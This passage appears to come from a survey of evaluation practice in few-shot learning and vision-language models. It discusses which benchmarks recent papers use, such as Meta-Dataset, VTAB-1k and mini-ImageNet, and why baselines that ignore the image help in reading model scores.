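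Papers on parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) usually adapt a single pre-trained network, so their scores are little help in choosing a network. Some other papers, such as *Spatial Priors via Space Filling Curves*, use VTAB-1k to test network designs.

Meta-Dataset is still in use, sometimes in a changed form. *Reclaiming Lost Text Layers for Source-Free Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning* (2026) uses it to test ways of adapting CLIP, and reports that its method improves on LoRA by about three points with one labelled image per class. Its tests use a fixed one or five labelled images per class, although Meta-Dataset was designed to vary that number.

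Many few-shot papers have kept to mini-ImageNet and similar datasets. *SRasP* (2026) and *IPEC* (2026) add the same eight test datasets, which cover chest X-rays, skin lesions, satellite images, crop diseases, birds, cars, places and plants. *MPA* (2026) uses six of these, and *DVLA-RL* (2026) also tests on familiar datasets but not Meta-Dataset. Convenience may be one reason for these choices, since Ullah and colleagues list Meta-Dataset at 210 gigabytes and mini-ImageNet at 1.

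These collections include unfamiliar kinds of image. *Addressing Exacerbated Attention Sink for Source-Free Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning* (2026) describes the chest X-rays as the furthest of its four test datasets from ordinary photographs. But switching datasets does not always change the subject matter. *Are We Really Doing Few-Shot Learning?* points out that some studies treat mini-ImageNet and tieredImageNet as different sources, although both come from ImageNet.

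Other researchers choose their own specialised tests. *Universal Algorithm-Implicit Learning* (2026) tests meta-learners on medical images and paintings that were not in their training data, then uses models trained only on images to classify film reviews and music.

Researchers often test multimodal models, which take both pictures and text, by asking them questions about an image, since this requires no new output layer. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) tests models on counts, positions and distances in biological images, much like VTAB's structured tasks. It compares each score with that of a strategy that ignores the image. For counting, the best model scored 0.80, while always giving the most common number scored 0.50. On several tasks, models did worse than such a strategy. A similar baseline would help readers interpret VTAB's Retinopathy results, since one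 label seems to be very common in that task.

*Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (2026) studied how well question-answering benchmarks predict one another. It chose five that best preserved the overall ranking of 132 older models. When newer models brought the total to 203, those five still did at least as well as 99.9% of all possible sets of five. Even random sets did reasonably well, because a few underlying factors account for most of the differences in the models' scores. This agreement means models can be tested on fewer benchmarks, but all the benchmarks could still miss an ability that a new task needs.
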